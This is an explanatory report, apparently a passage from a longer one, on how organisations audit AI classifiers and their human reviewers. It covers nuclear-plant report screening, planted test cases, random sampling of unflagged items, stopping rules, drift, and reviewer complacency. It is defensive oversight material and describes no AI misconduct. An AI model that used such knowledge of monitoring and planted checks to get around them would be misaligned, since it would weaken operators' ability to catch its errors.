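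The most serious objection is that a planted case could affect a real decision. An invented leak might send a crew to repair equipment that isn't leaking, or a real leak with a deliberately wrong label might go unrepaired. Houston's precautions are a useful model. Its analysts search for fingerprints from property and other non-violent crimes only in the local database, so it invents only crimes of those kinds, such as burglaries, to keep planted prints out of state and national databases. An internal list stops planted DNA profiles from reaching the national database.

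A nuclear plant could mark each planted report with a tag that only its quality staff can see, and have the software hold any resulting work order for them to remove. The same tag should keep planted reports out of trend statistics and the classifier's training data. The plant should never put a false "not serious" label on a live problem, since old or invented reports work just as well for testing. Screeners also need a rule to treat a suspected test as real until the quality staff confirm that it is a test. Otherwise someone may dismiss a real emergency as a test because it looks too dramatic.

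### Following a correction to the end

Catching an error does not help if nobody acts on the correction, as when police still responded to the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to exercise independent judgement. A planted case can test several of these if the quality staff also track what happens after the reviewer's decision.

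If screeners catch 75% of wrong labels, the person who settles disagreements upholds 90% of those corrections, and 90% of the upheld corrections reach the right maintenance group, then only 61% of the errors lead to the right action (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9). Of 200 wrong labels, nearly 80 would not lead to the right action, although screeners would miss only 50. Recording where each planted case stops shows which step to repair. The overlooked fingerprint request in Houston was a fault of this sort, and the laboratory responded by having the technicians who deliver evidence also check for such requests.

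Some planted cases should require an unwelcome correction, such as one that would delay restarting a reactor. If screeners catch these errors as often as others but managers reverse the corrections more often, the screeners have too little authority. The quality staff would have to stop the exercise before it affected the real schedule, so they would need the agreement of a senior manager who knew about the test.

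The testing programme can fail too. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports had sent no TIP results to the national database in 2013. Officials said that incompatible software had left TIP switched off on some new scanners for long periods. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, has since acted on GAO's recommendation to collect complete results. But in 2019, GAO found that the agency still could not ensure efficient progress in fixing the weaknesses revealed by its covert tests.

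## Estimating how many errors were missed

To estimate how many real serious cases remain among those nobody read, an organisation needs to audit a random sample of unflagged or automatically closed cases. Planted cases can't provide this estimate because they only show how well reviewers catch errors that the organisation has made up.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, study AI agents that pass selected items to a human expert. They prove that the expert's judgements on those items, however many, cannot establish recall without assumptions about the agents' mistakes. In the 10,000-report example, staff find 190 serious reports among those the classifier flagged. The records of the flagged reports are consistent with 100% recall, if all 8,830 unflagged reports were harmless, and with 2% recall, if all of them were serious.

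### What a clean sample proves

Ten of the 8,830 unflagged reports are in fact serious. Suppose auditors who never make mistakes reread 500 of the 8,830, chosen at random. The chance that they find none of the ten is about

(1 − 500/8,830)¹⁰ = 56%.

A clean sample is therefore the most likely result, and it doesn't mean that the classifier missed nothing. The auditors can still calculate how common misses could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If a share p of the unflagged reports is serious, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For a sample of 500, 3/n is 0.6%, or 53 of the 8,830 unflagged reports. Recall could therefore be as low as 190 out of 243, or 78%.

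| Unflagged reports reread | Chance of finding none of the ten misses | Misses a clean sample can't rule out | Lowest plausible recall | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 265 | 42% | 8 |
| 500 | 56% | 53 | 78% | 42 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 26 | 88% | 83 |
| 2,300 | 5% | 12 | 94% | 192 |

The auditors need to reread about 2,300 reports, roughly a quarter of the unflagged ones, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses. Serious reports are so rare that even an error rate below 0.6% could mean missing 53 of them, more than a fifth of the total.

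If the sample of 500 contains one miss, the auditors should multiply that one miss by 8,830/500 and estimate about 18 misses in total. The 95% range runs from one to nearly 100. A plant can narrow the range by combining several years of samples, as long as the classifier and the incoming reports haven't changed much. Five years of samples with no misses, at 500 reports a year, would bring the upper limit down to about 11 misses a year.

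Most plants cannot check enough reports to confirm a very low error rate. Under EPRI's threshold rule, a plant that loses $1,000,000 from each error needs its automated answers to be right 99.99% of the time. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no errors, which would cover every report the plant produces in three years. If the auditors found one error, they would need about 47,000 checks.

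These calculations treat the number of serious reports among the flagged ones, 190, as known. If staff don't read every flagged report, they have to estimate that number from a second sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a method for combining the two estimates. Either estimate can be wrong, so an organisation that wants 95% confidence in its recall has to divide the 5% risk of error between them.

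### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are usually more common just below the threshold than far below it. Auditors can find more of them by sampling a larger share of the reports with borderline scores. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling by giving each sampled report a weight equal to the number of reports it represents.

Suppose 800 of the unflagged reports score just below the threshold and contain eight of the ten misses. The remaining 8,030 score well below it and contain the other two. The auditors draw 200 reports from the first group and 300 from the second, and the table shows a typical result.

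| Group | Reports | Sampled | Weight | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 800 | 200 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Well below the threshold | 8,030 | 300 | 26.8 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is eight misses, close to the true number of ten. Without the weights, scaling up two misses in 500 reports to all 8,830 would give an estimate of 35. Over many repetitions, the weighted estimate would typically be off by about nine misses, compared with 13 for a simple random sample of 500.

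This method reveals less about the classifier's confident errors, though. The auditors found no misses in 300 of the 8,030 low-scoring reports, but there could still be about 80 in that group. If they moved even more of the sample towards the threshold, they would learn less about these errors, which other forms of review are least likely to catch. A plant that mainly wants an upper limit on its misses may do better with a simple random sample, while borderline reports are more useful for improving the classifier or adjusting its threshold.

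*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this kind of sampling to test an AI that searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses. A first screen picked out possible cases, and the model then gave each one a probability. The researchers checked 174 reports, taking many from the ambiguous middle of the probability range and some at random from each end. After weighting, they estimated that the model found 99.9% of the relevant reports that had passed the first screen. They estimated the first screen's misses separately and added them to the total.

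### EPRI's sampling rate

EPRI recommends that, in the long run, screeners handle a random 5–10% of the reports that software could settle alone, without knowing which reports these are. The rate should be higher when the system is new or has just changed.

The rule of three gives a simple way to judge this advice. If auditors check a share s of the unflagged reports and find no misses, there could still be about 3/s misses, however many reports there are. That is 60 misses at a 5% sampling rate and 30 at 10%, so recall in the example could be as low as 76% or 86%, respectively. Plants that pool their reports get a tighter bound on recall from the same sampling rate, because 60 misses is a smaller share of a larger number of serious reports.

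EPRI measures the share of sampled reports that the software classified correctly. At a plant where 2,000 of 10,000 reports skip the committee, a 5–10% sample of those 2,000 is 100 to 200 reports. If the software classifies every sampled report correctly, its error rate is probably below 3% with a sample of 100, or below 1.5% with a sample of 200. Either sample is large enough to support the 96% accuracy threshold that EPRI calculates for errors costing $2,400, but far too small to support 99.99%.

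The sample also supplies new training data. Once software decides a type of report on its own, screeners no longer make decisions about it. EPRI warns against training the next model on the software's own answers, because the model would become more confident without learning anything new. The sampled reports have human decisions, and because the plant chose them at random, they avoid the bias of training only on cases somebody had a reason to examine.

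EPRI also recommends storing the threshold, the model version, the possible classes and the input data for every automated report. Without this record, an auditor who finds an error in an old report can't tell whether the current model would repeat it.

### When the auditors make mistakes

The estimates so far assume that auditors make no mistakes. In practice, auditors are often the same people who screen reports, with the same error rate of 1–2% or more. EPRI warns that a plant will struggle to verify an AI error rate near or below the manual one, because when the AI and an auditor disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong.

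For rare cases, the problem is worse than those percentages suggest. Suppose auditors catch 90% of serious reports and wrongly call 1% of harmless ones serious. In a random sample of 500 unflagged reports, they will on average report 5.5 misses, of which five are harmless. Scaled up, that gives about 97 misses instead of ten. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation, where labelling errors push up the measured rate of rare violations. It uses a standard correction:

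true share = (observed share − f) / (r − f),

where f is the share of harmless cases that auditors wrongly call serious and r is the share of serious cases they catch.

With the right values, the formula gives the ten misses on average. But the result depends heavily on f, which few plants could measure to within 0.1 percentage points. If a plant assumes that f is 1%, the formula gives 20 misses when f is really 1.1% and none when it is really 0.9%.

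Rechecking the apparent misses is more practical. The sample contains only five or six, so a plant can have several experienced people examine each one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach in medicine. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently rated each AI decision in a weighted sample, and three senior physicians settled the cases where the ratings differed widely.

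Rechecking the reports that auditors flag as misses removes false misses, but it doesn't find the ones auditors overlooked, because nobody rereads the reports they called harmless. Planting known errors in the sample can help estimate how often auditors overlook them. If auditors catch 75% of planted errors, finding no misses in 500 reports is about as informative as finding none in 375 perfectly read reports. The upper limit on misses then rises from 53 to 71, and the lowest plausible recall falls from 78% to 73%. These figures are still too optimistic if real misses are harder to recognise than planted ones.

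One person's answer is a poor standard for checking the AI's trend codes, because EPRI puts the manual error rate for these codes above 25%. A perfect AI would appear to be wrong on more than a quarter of the reports. The plant would have to agree on clearer definitions of the codes before using reviewers' answers to measure the AI's errors.

### Estimating from two reviewers' overlap

Two people who read the same reports independently provide another way to estimate misses. Suppose the first finds 30 serious reports, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first also finds 75% of all serious reports, there must be 40 in total:

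30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 18 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

Together the two reviewers found 36 of the estimated 40 errors, so they both missed about four. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many turn up again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have also used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection, and describes how false entries push the estimate up. If three of the first reviewer's 30 reports were harmless, and the second reviewer had not listed them, the correct estimate of the total would be 27 × 24 / 18, or 36 errors instead of 40.

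The estimate assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding a serious report does not depend on whether the other finds it. This is probably false when both reviewers have seen the AI's answer. Suppose both skipped another 20 serious reports because the AI had labeled them "not serious". The counts would still be 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60. Vague wording has the same effect because it makes both reviewers miss the same reports.

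Chang and Zhang show that the method still gives a minimum number of missed cases as long as one reviewer finding a case does not make the other less likely to find it. In their invented example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of them. Each AI reviewer finds 30 of the accepted papers alone, each pair shares another six, and all three find the remaining 12. Among the papers the third reviewer did not select, the first two each find 30 alone and six together, so all three must have missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Recall is therefore at most 44%, even though the experts accepted 60% of the papers they saw.

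The calculation doesn't give a maximum for the number of missed papers. To find one, the experts would have to read some of the 800 rejected papers. With a random sample of 192, they could estimate the number missed to within about 50, with 95% confidence.

The estimate is sometimes too high. If one reviewer specialises in pumps and the other in electrical faults, their lists will overlap little even if together they miss almost nothing. Chang and Zhang suggest applying the method within each speciality. A plant should also hide the AI's answers from both reviewers and keep their lists separate until both have finished.

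### Checking fishing logbooks against video

One of the most thoroughly documented random audits in environmental protection is in British Columbia's groundfish fishery, where people check part of the skipper's logbook against video. The audit does not involve AI, but the logbook corresponds to the classifier's answer.

The programme began in 2006 for boats that fish with hooks or traps. Each boat has quotas for several species, including yelloweye rockfish, whose numbers worried conservationists and fishery managers. Crews that catch halibut also catch some rockfish. If a boat has too little rockfish quota, the skipper has a reason to throw the rockfish overboard and leave them out of the logbook. An observer on board could prevent this, but the industry considered it too expensive to put one on every small boat.

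Instead, cameras record every haul. *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) describes how the video is used to check the crew's logbook. Within two weeks of a boat's return, reviewers pick 10% of the trip's hauls at random, with a minimum of one. They count the fish of each species in the video and compare their counts with the logbook. If the numbers agree within a set tolerance, the whole logbook becomes an official record. If they don't, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the trip's video and for an observer on the next trip. Contractors also count the fish at the dock, which can reveal fish that the crew recorded and then dumped.

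If a skipper hides fish from one haul in ten on every trip, and reviewers watch one haul from each trip, the chance of discovery is 10% on a single trip and 65% over ten trips. The penalty is expensive enough that fishers on the design team said they would not risk misreporting even a few fish. Audits of AI lack this deterrent effect, because the possibility of a check does not make a classifier more accurate.

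Stanley and colleagues also used the reviewers' counts to estimate the total catch without relying on the logbooks. This was possible because the counts came from a random sample of hauls. For each part of the fleet, they multiplied the average catch per haul by the number of hauls, then added the results. For the year to March 2009, the estimate closely matched the official total.

The match is encouraging but not conclusive. The 95% range around the video estimate was about 30% either way, so a moderate amount of catch could have gone unrecorded. The logbook and video totals also agreed closely for the hauls that reviewers watched, which is better evidence.

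The audit had several gaps:

- Reviewers watched no video from 6% of the 1,274 trips. Some cameras had failed, and some footage was too dark or the lens was covered in slime. A skipper who could cause such failures could avoid the audit.
- Of more than 8,000 fish that reviewers identified as yelloweye rockfish, 369 could have been a similar species, canary rockfish. The reference answer was therefore uncertain by up to about 5%.
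- A skipper could underreport by 5%, then dump another 5% before landing, and stay within both tolerances. If everyone did this, the real catch could exceed the reported catch by 10% or more.

The first gap also matters for AI audits. If auditors can't classify 30 of 500 sampled reports because the text is too short, counting those reports as correct would hide any misses among them. Even one hidden miss would represent about 18 in the full set of unflagged reports. Stanley and colleagues recommend looking for patterns in the trips that reviewers could not check, such as repeated camera failures on the same boat.

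Monitoring cost about C$2.6 million a year, and the industry paid roughly three-quarters of it. Fishers and the government therefore considered halving the review rate to 5%, especially for boats with a good record. Stanley and colleagues expected that some fishers might then underreport more. The video estimate would have a wider margin of error but remain unbiased, so managers could still detect a large problem.

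*The commercial groundfish integration program*, from Canada's fisheries department (DFO), still describes a 10% logbook check, with a possible full review at the skipper's expense. Australian reviewers watch at least 10% of each boat's hauls and at least one a month, according to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*. In one fishery, they review all the footage for contact with protected species in areas important to Australian sea lions. Full review makes sense when a single missed event matters, because a 10% sample would miss nine out of ten events.

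An agency also has to carry out the checks it promises. *Fisheries Failure*, by Pacific Wild, a conservation group that campaigns against current practice, describes a 2023 report by Canada's federal auditors on dockside monitoring. The auditors found that in 60% of the cases where the fisheries department claimed to have met its coverage targets, it had either missed them or could not produce the data to show it had met them.

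### When to stop reading studies

Scientists who review the evidence on a pollutant may start with thousands of abstracts. Screening software learns from the abstracts they have already read and puts the unread ones most likely to be relevant first. As with EPA's ranking of air-quality studies, reviewers miss any relevant study that comes after the point where they stop reading.

A common rule is to stop screening after a certain number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested this on 21 sets of papers that people had already screened in full. Stopping after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed a target of 95% recall in 39% of runs. One reason is that the software's ranking may turn up nothing relevant for a while and then reach a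 new cluster of relevant papers.

Another approach is to read a random sample first, estimate the total number of relevant papers and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate what would happen with 20,000 papers, of which 500 are relevant, and an opening sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low and the team stops too early. In 29%, it is so high that the team reads everything, and in the remaining 23% the method works as intended.

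Their own rule uses the same reasoning as the audit of unflagged reports. The team chooses a recall target and calculates the smallest number of unread relevant papers that would put recall below it. It then reads unread papers at random until finding so few relevant ones would have less than a 5% chance if that many had remained.

One test set had 5,999 papers, 47 of them relevant. When a simulated reviewer had found 45, recall was just above the 95% target, but 5,029 papers were still unread. If three of those had been relevant, recall would have been below the target. To rule that out, the reviewer would have to read a random sample of about 3,200 unread papers and find no relevant ones. In another set, the reviewer had to rule out 13 relevant papers among 3,369 unread ones, and a sample of about 700 with no relevant papers would be enough. The rule therefore saves the least reading when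 relevant papers are rare.

A faster version treats papers already read in ranked order as if they were a random sample. This should overestimate how many relevant papers remain, because a useful ranking puts more relevant papers near the front than chance would. In the tests, this version missed the target in about 1% of runs and saved 17% of the reading. The version with a true random sample missed it in 3.3% of runs and saved 15%.

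In a much larger comparison, *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of papers. The table gives results for some of the methods with a 95% recall target. Extra reading is the share of papers after the ideal stopping point that people would still have read.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Extra reading |
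|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Estimate from the AI's scores, with a margin for error | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Curve fitted to the papers found so far | 23% | 84% | 37% |
| Estimate from an opening random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
| Estimate from the AI's scores alone | 91% | 24% | Usually stopped too early |

Stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant papers did badly, averaging 34% recall across the settings tested. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only method that never stopped before reaching the target at any of the four recall targets, from 80% to 99%. Müller-Hansen also worked on the comparison, but the researchers disclose this and have published their code and raw results.

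The comparison mostly covers sets of at least 1,000 papers in which more than 1% are relevant, so it provides little evidence about much rarer cases, such as the serious ones among a plant's unflagged reports. The original reviewers' decisions also serve as the reference answers, so a relevant paper they rejected doesn't count as a miss.

Many popular screening tools offer a ranking without a statistical stopping rule, and some don't provide the information needed to calculate one outside the tool. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that anyone who stops early should be able to state a recall level and how confident they are that they reached it. The size of any shortfall in recall also matters. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (2025) classes a shortfall of less than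 1% as a minor error, which distinguishes a review that reached 94.5% recall from one that reached 60%.

Some researchers want to replace recall targets. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision, because a recall target can force people to read papers that would not change the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also takes into account the effort of reading and the harm from a wrong decision. These methods are sensible if the unread studies resemble the ones people have read. But if the software has given a low rank to the only study that found harm, the evidence will look sufficient without it. A random check of 10% of the unread studies will have only a one-in-ten chance of including it.

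## How review weakens over time

An audit measures how well review worked during the period it sampled. If a plant rereads 500 reports in March and finds few errors, that result is much weaker evidence about review the following March. By then, the rules and the reports may have changed, and the screeners may check less carefully after another year of seeing the software get most answers right.

### Three kinds of drift

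EPRI distinguishes three kinds of drift that can result from ordinary events at a nuclear plant. Concept drift is a change in what a class means, such as when a plant rewrites a procedure so that certain reports count as conditions adverse to quality. Prediction drift is a change in how often each class occurs. For example, during a maintenance outage, workers may report serious problems with equipment near the reactor far more often. Feature drift is a change in the input, such as shorter descriptions after workers start writing reports in a new mobile app.

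A new procedure can greatly reduce the classifier's recall in the 10,000-report example. Suppose that under the new procedure, 100 reports a year that used to count as harmless now count as serious. The classifier learned the old rule, so it still flags only 10% of them, the same share as for harmless reports. It now flags 200 of 300 serious reports, and its recall falls from 95% to 67%, although neither the software nor the reports have changed.

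If an outage raises the share of serious reports from 2% to 6%, the classifier may still flag 95% of them, but the share of serious reports among the unflagged ones rises from 0.11% to 0.35%. The classifier's scores also become too low. A report that it gives a 1% chance of being serious now has about a 3% chance, so a threshold chosen for normal operation leaves too many serious reports unflagged.

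Shorter reports may leave out the detail that shows a problem is serious. A software change can also accidentally keep that detail from the classifier. EPRI gives the example of an entry form that moves the summary to a new field while the classifier keeps reading the old one.

### What drift tests detect

Plants can run statistical tests that compare incoming reports with the training data. One that EPRI lists, the Population Stability Index, sorts the reports into groups and adds up the following for every group:

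(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 20% of the training reports had fewer than 20 words, and the app raises that share to 50%. The population stability index is then 0.42, and analysts commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major change. This high value doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, because the classifier may handle short reports well.

These tests easily miss changes in rare kinds of report. If reports about a new type of valve rise from 10 to 50 in every 10,000, the index is only 0.006, even if the classifier gets most of them wrong. A test on incoming reports would also miss the new procedure, because the reports read as before and only the right answers have changed. To detect the change, people have to classify some reports under the new rule and compare their answers with the software's.

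It is better to hear about a change before it happens. One utility in EPRI's survey added notes to its plant procedures requiring anyone who revises a step the software depends on to notify the software's owner. Screeners can adapt to a new rule as soon as they read about it, but a classifier needs new examples. Until it has them, the plant can send all affected reports, such as any that contain the word "injury", to the committee. It can also reclassify old reports under the new rule and retrain the model on them.

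### Retraining on the software's own answers

EPRI considers quarterly or annual retraining a fairly robust way to keep up with drift. But when the software closes a report, the only new label for that report is the software's own, unless the report is included in an audit sample.

Suppose the training data contain 100 reports about one kind of alarm, three of them serious. The model gives such a report a 97% chance of being harmless. That is above the plant's 96% threshold, so the software closes all 100 that arrive the next year, including three serious ones. If the plant adds all 100 to the training data as harmless, only three of the 200 reports are labeled serious, and the retrained model's confidence rises to 98.5%. After another year of this, it reaches 99%. The true rate of serious reports is still three in 100, but the software would now close them all even if the plant raised its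 threshold to 98%.

EPRI tells plants to mark automated records and leave them out of training. This makes easy reports too scarce in the training data, so plants also have to correct for that. For example, if screeners see a random 10% of the reports that the software could have closed, each report they see should count ten times in training.

When a screener accepts an answer the software filled in, the plant records a human decision, even if the screener barely looked at the report. Training the next model on many such decisions could teach it to repeat the previous model's mistakes. Decisions that screeners made before seeing the software's answer are safer training data.

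Audits of the old model provide little evidence of how well a retrained one will work. EPRI suggests giving the new model a small share of the reports at first and increasing the share if it does well.

### Vigilance after long, reliable use

A classifier can also stay accurate for years while the people checking it become less careful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

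Much of this research concerns people who monitor equipment rather than read documents. The closest field data come from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval rates for code written by people fell.

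Approval rates rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date, so improvements in the AI probably don't explain the increase. The typical size of the AI's changes also stayed the same, though size is only a rough measure of difficulty. The reviewers may have learned which changes they could safely approve, so approval rates alone cannot show whether they let more errors through.

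Using AI can also affect how people work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading comprehension. After 10–15 minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never used it. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so this looks more like reduced effort than lost skill.

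### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did many procedures without it.

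In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients. In roughly the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Because this was an observational study comparing two periods, something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time.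 He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent searching.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that neither adenomas per patient nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first half of this objection is weak, because adenomas per patient fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, however, did not fall at all.

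Lost skill alone also does not easily explain the detection rate with the AI switched on. That rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. The difference could be chance, or the patients or working conditions may have changed.

A 2026 follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no clear loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row can be compared.

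| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Unassisted detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the final figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so a fall of five points is still possible.

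Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Its doctors worked both with and without AI from 2021 to 2023, and their unassisted detection did not decline. However, three years of ordinary practice could have offset a loss.

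In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura writes that the studies' methods differ too much to support definitive conclusions. The Polish researchers call their study hypothesis-generating in their reply to several letters. One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), carries the study's title.

### Slow review of long documents

A doctor has minutes to search a bowel, but a nuclear safety review can take months and a licensing decision years. Stein argues that this slower pace helps in some ways. Reviewers have less reason to accept the first plausible answer, several people check the work in turn, and reviewers write down their reasons, which others can challenge.

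Stein also expects slow review to create risks of its own:

- **Habituation:** After months or years with a reliable system, reviewers may start to treat its silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.
- **Offloading:** Some submissions are too long for anyone to understand in full, so reviewers have a strong incentive to accept the AI's check instead of doing their own.
- **Loss of skill:** Staff who no longer do routine checks may lose the fluency they need to notice when the AI does them badly.
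- **Diffused responsibility:** When several people sign off a review, each may assume that somebody else checked the AI's work.

Few nuclear regulators use AI for this work yet, so Stein relies mainly on evidence from other fields, which is stronger for some of these risks than for others. For diffused responsibility, Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that automation had failed to flag. In related experiments, people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, and having to follow a procedure was less effective at preventing errors. The colonoscopy studies do not settle whether professionals lose skill, and the code reviews are only indirect evidence of habituation in safety work.

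Even so, the argument gives regulators a good reason to keep testing. People who review carefully when a system is new may be less careful after two years of seeing it get things right.

### Noticing the decline

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several warning signs: reviewers spend less time on each case while approving the same share, disagree with the AI less often, or miss planted errors. Stein recommends tracking similar measures.

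The rate of disagreement is hard to interpret by itself. In this invented example, reviewers never change a correct label.

| | Labels the AI gets wrong | Errors reviewers catch | Labels reviewers correct | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2% | 75% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Later, if the AI improves | 1% | 75% | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| Later, if drift sets in and reviewers grow careless | 4% | 37.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

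In the second row, corrections fall by half although the reviewers are as careful as before. In the third, the correction rate is the same as in the first year, but five times as many labels stay wrong.

Planted cases measure the catch rate directly, and airports have shown that the practice can be kept up for years. But if a programme plants only a few cases, a decline may be slow to show. If screeners catch 30 of 40 planted errors one year and 22 of 40 the next, the drop from 75% to 55% is borderline and could still be due to chance.

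### Working without the AI

van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Stein proposes similar exercises for nuclear reviewers. This is a sound way to measure skill, and the colonoscopy researchers relied on unassisted procedures for their results. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that the cases have to be comparable, because people are likely to get more help from AI with difficult ones.

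It is much less clear that working without AI preserves skill, and none of these proposals is backed by a trial. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their procedures in the study without it. If they did lose skill, regular unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better.

More evidence supports training people on the automation's failures. Stein cites aviation research in which training reduced operators' uncritical reliance on automation but did not eliminate it. The reduction was greater when operators had experienced deliberately introduced failures than when they had only been told that failures were possible.

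### Returning to full human review

EPRI recommends an emergency stop that immediately ends automation and sends every report to people. A plant might use it if a retrained model performs badly or a changed field suddenly makes the classifier inaccurate. EPRI presents this as good practice and gives no results from a plant that has done it.

The stop only helps if enough people can take over, so EPRI also tells plants to maintain the procedures, software and skills for manual screening. Suppose a plant receives 10,000 reports a year, software handles half of them, and the plant has halved its screening capacity to match. About 192 reports arrive each week, and after a stop the staff can read only 96 of them. Four weeks later, nearly 400 reports are waiting, or more if the stop happens during an outage. The plant could train other staff to help, but they would need regular practice too.

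EPRI says a plant can save money by skipping monitoring if it uses cautious thresholds or automatic triggers that return work to people. The advice about triggers is partly contradictory, because a trigger needs some measurement to respond to. EPRI estimates that monitoring costs about $8,500 to $18,700 a year, much less than the $125,000 one plant pays for its screening software.

Neither EPRI nor Stein offers a tested level at which people should take over again. A plant could start by acting whenever screeners catch fewer than 24 of 40 planted errors. If their true catch rate stayed at 75%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one year in a hundred. If the rate fell to 55%, the rule would catch the decline about two-thirds of the time. Planting more errors would make the rule more reliable.

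If a new procedure has made the classifier unreliable, sending the affected reports to people is a good remedy, because they can apply the new rule at once. But if the screeners have become careless, more reports could make things worse, so the plant should first hide the AI's answers from them, reduce their caseload or retrain them.

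## Legal duties and outside audits

A plant that hides the AI's answers from its screeners, deliberately inserts wrong labels and rereads unflagged reports usually does so by choice. The main US and European rules on human oversight cover only some uses of AI, and they set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation can therefore follow the rules even if its reviewers miss most of the AI's mistakes.

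### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The main federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. A tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer.

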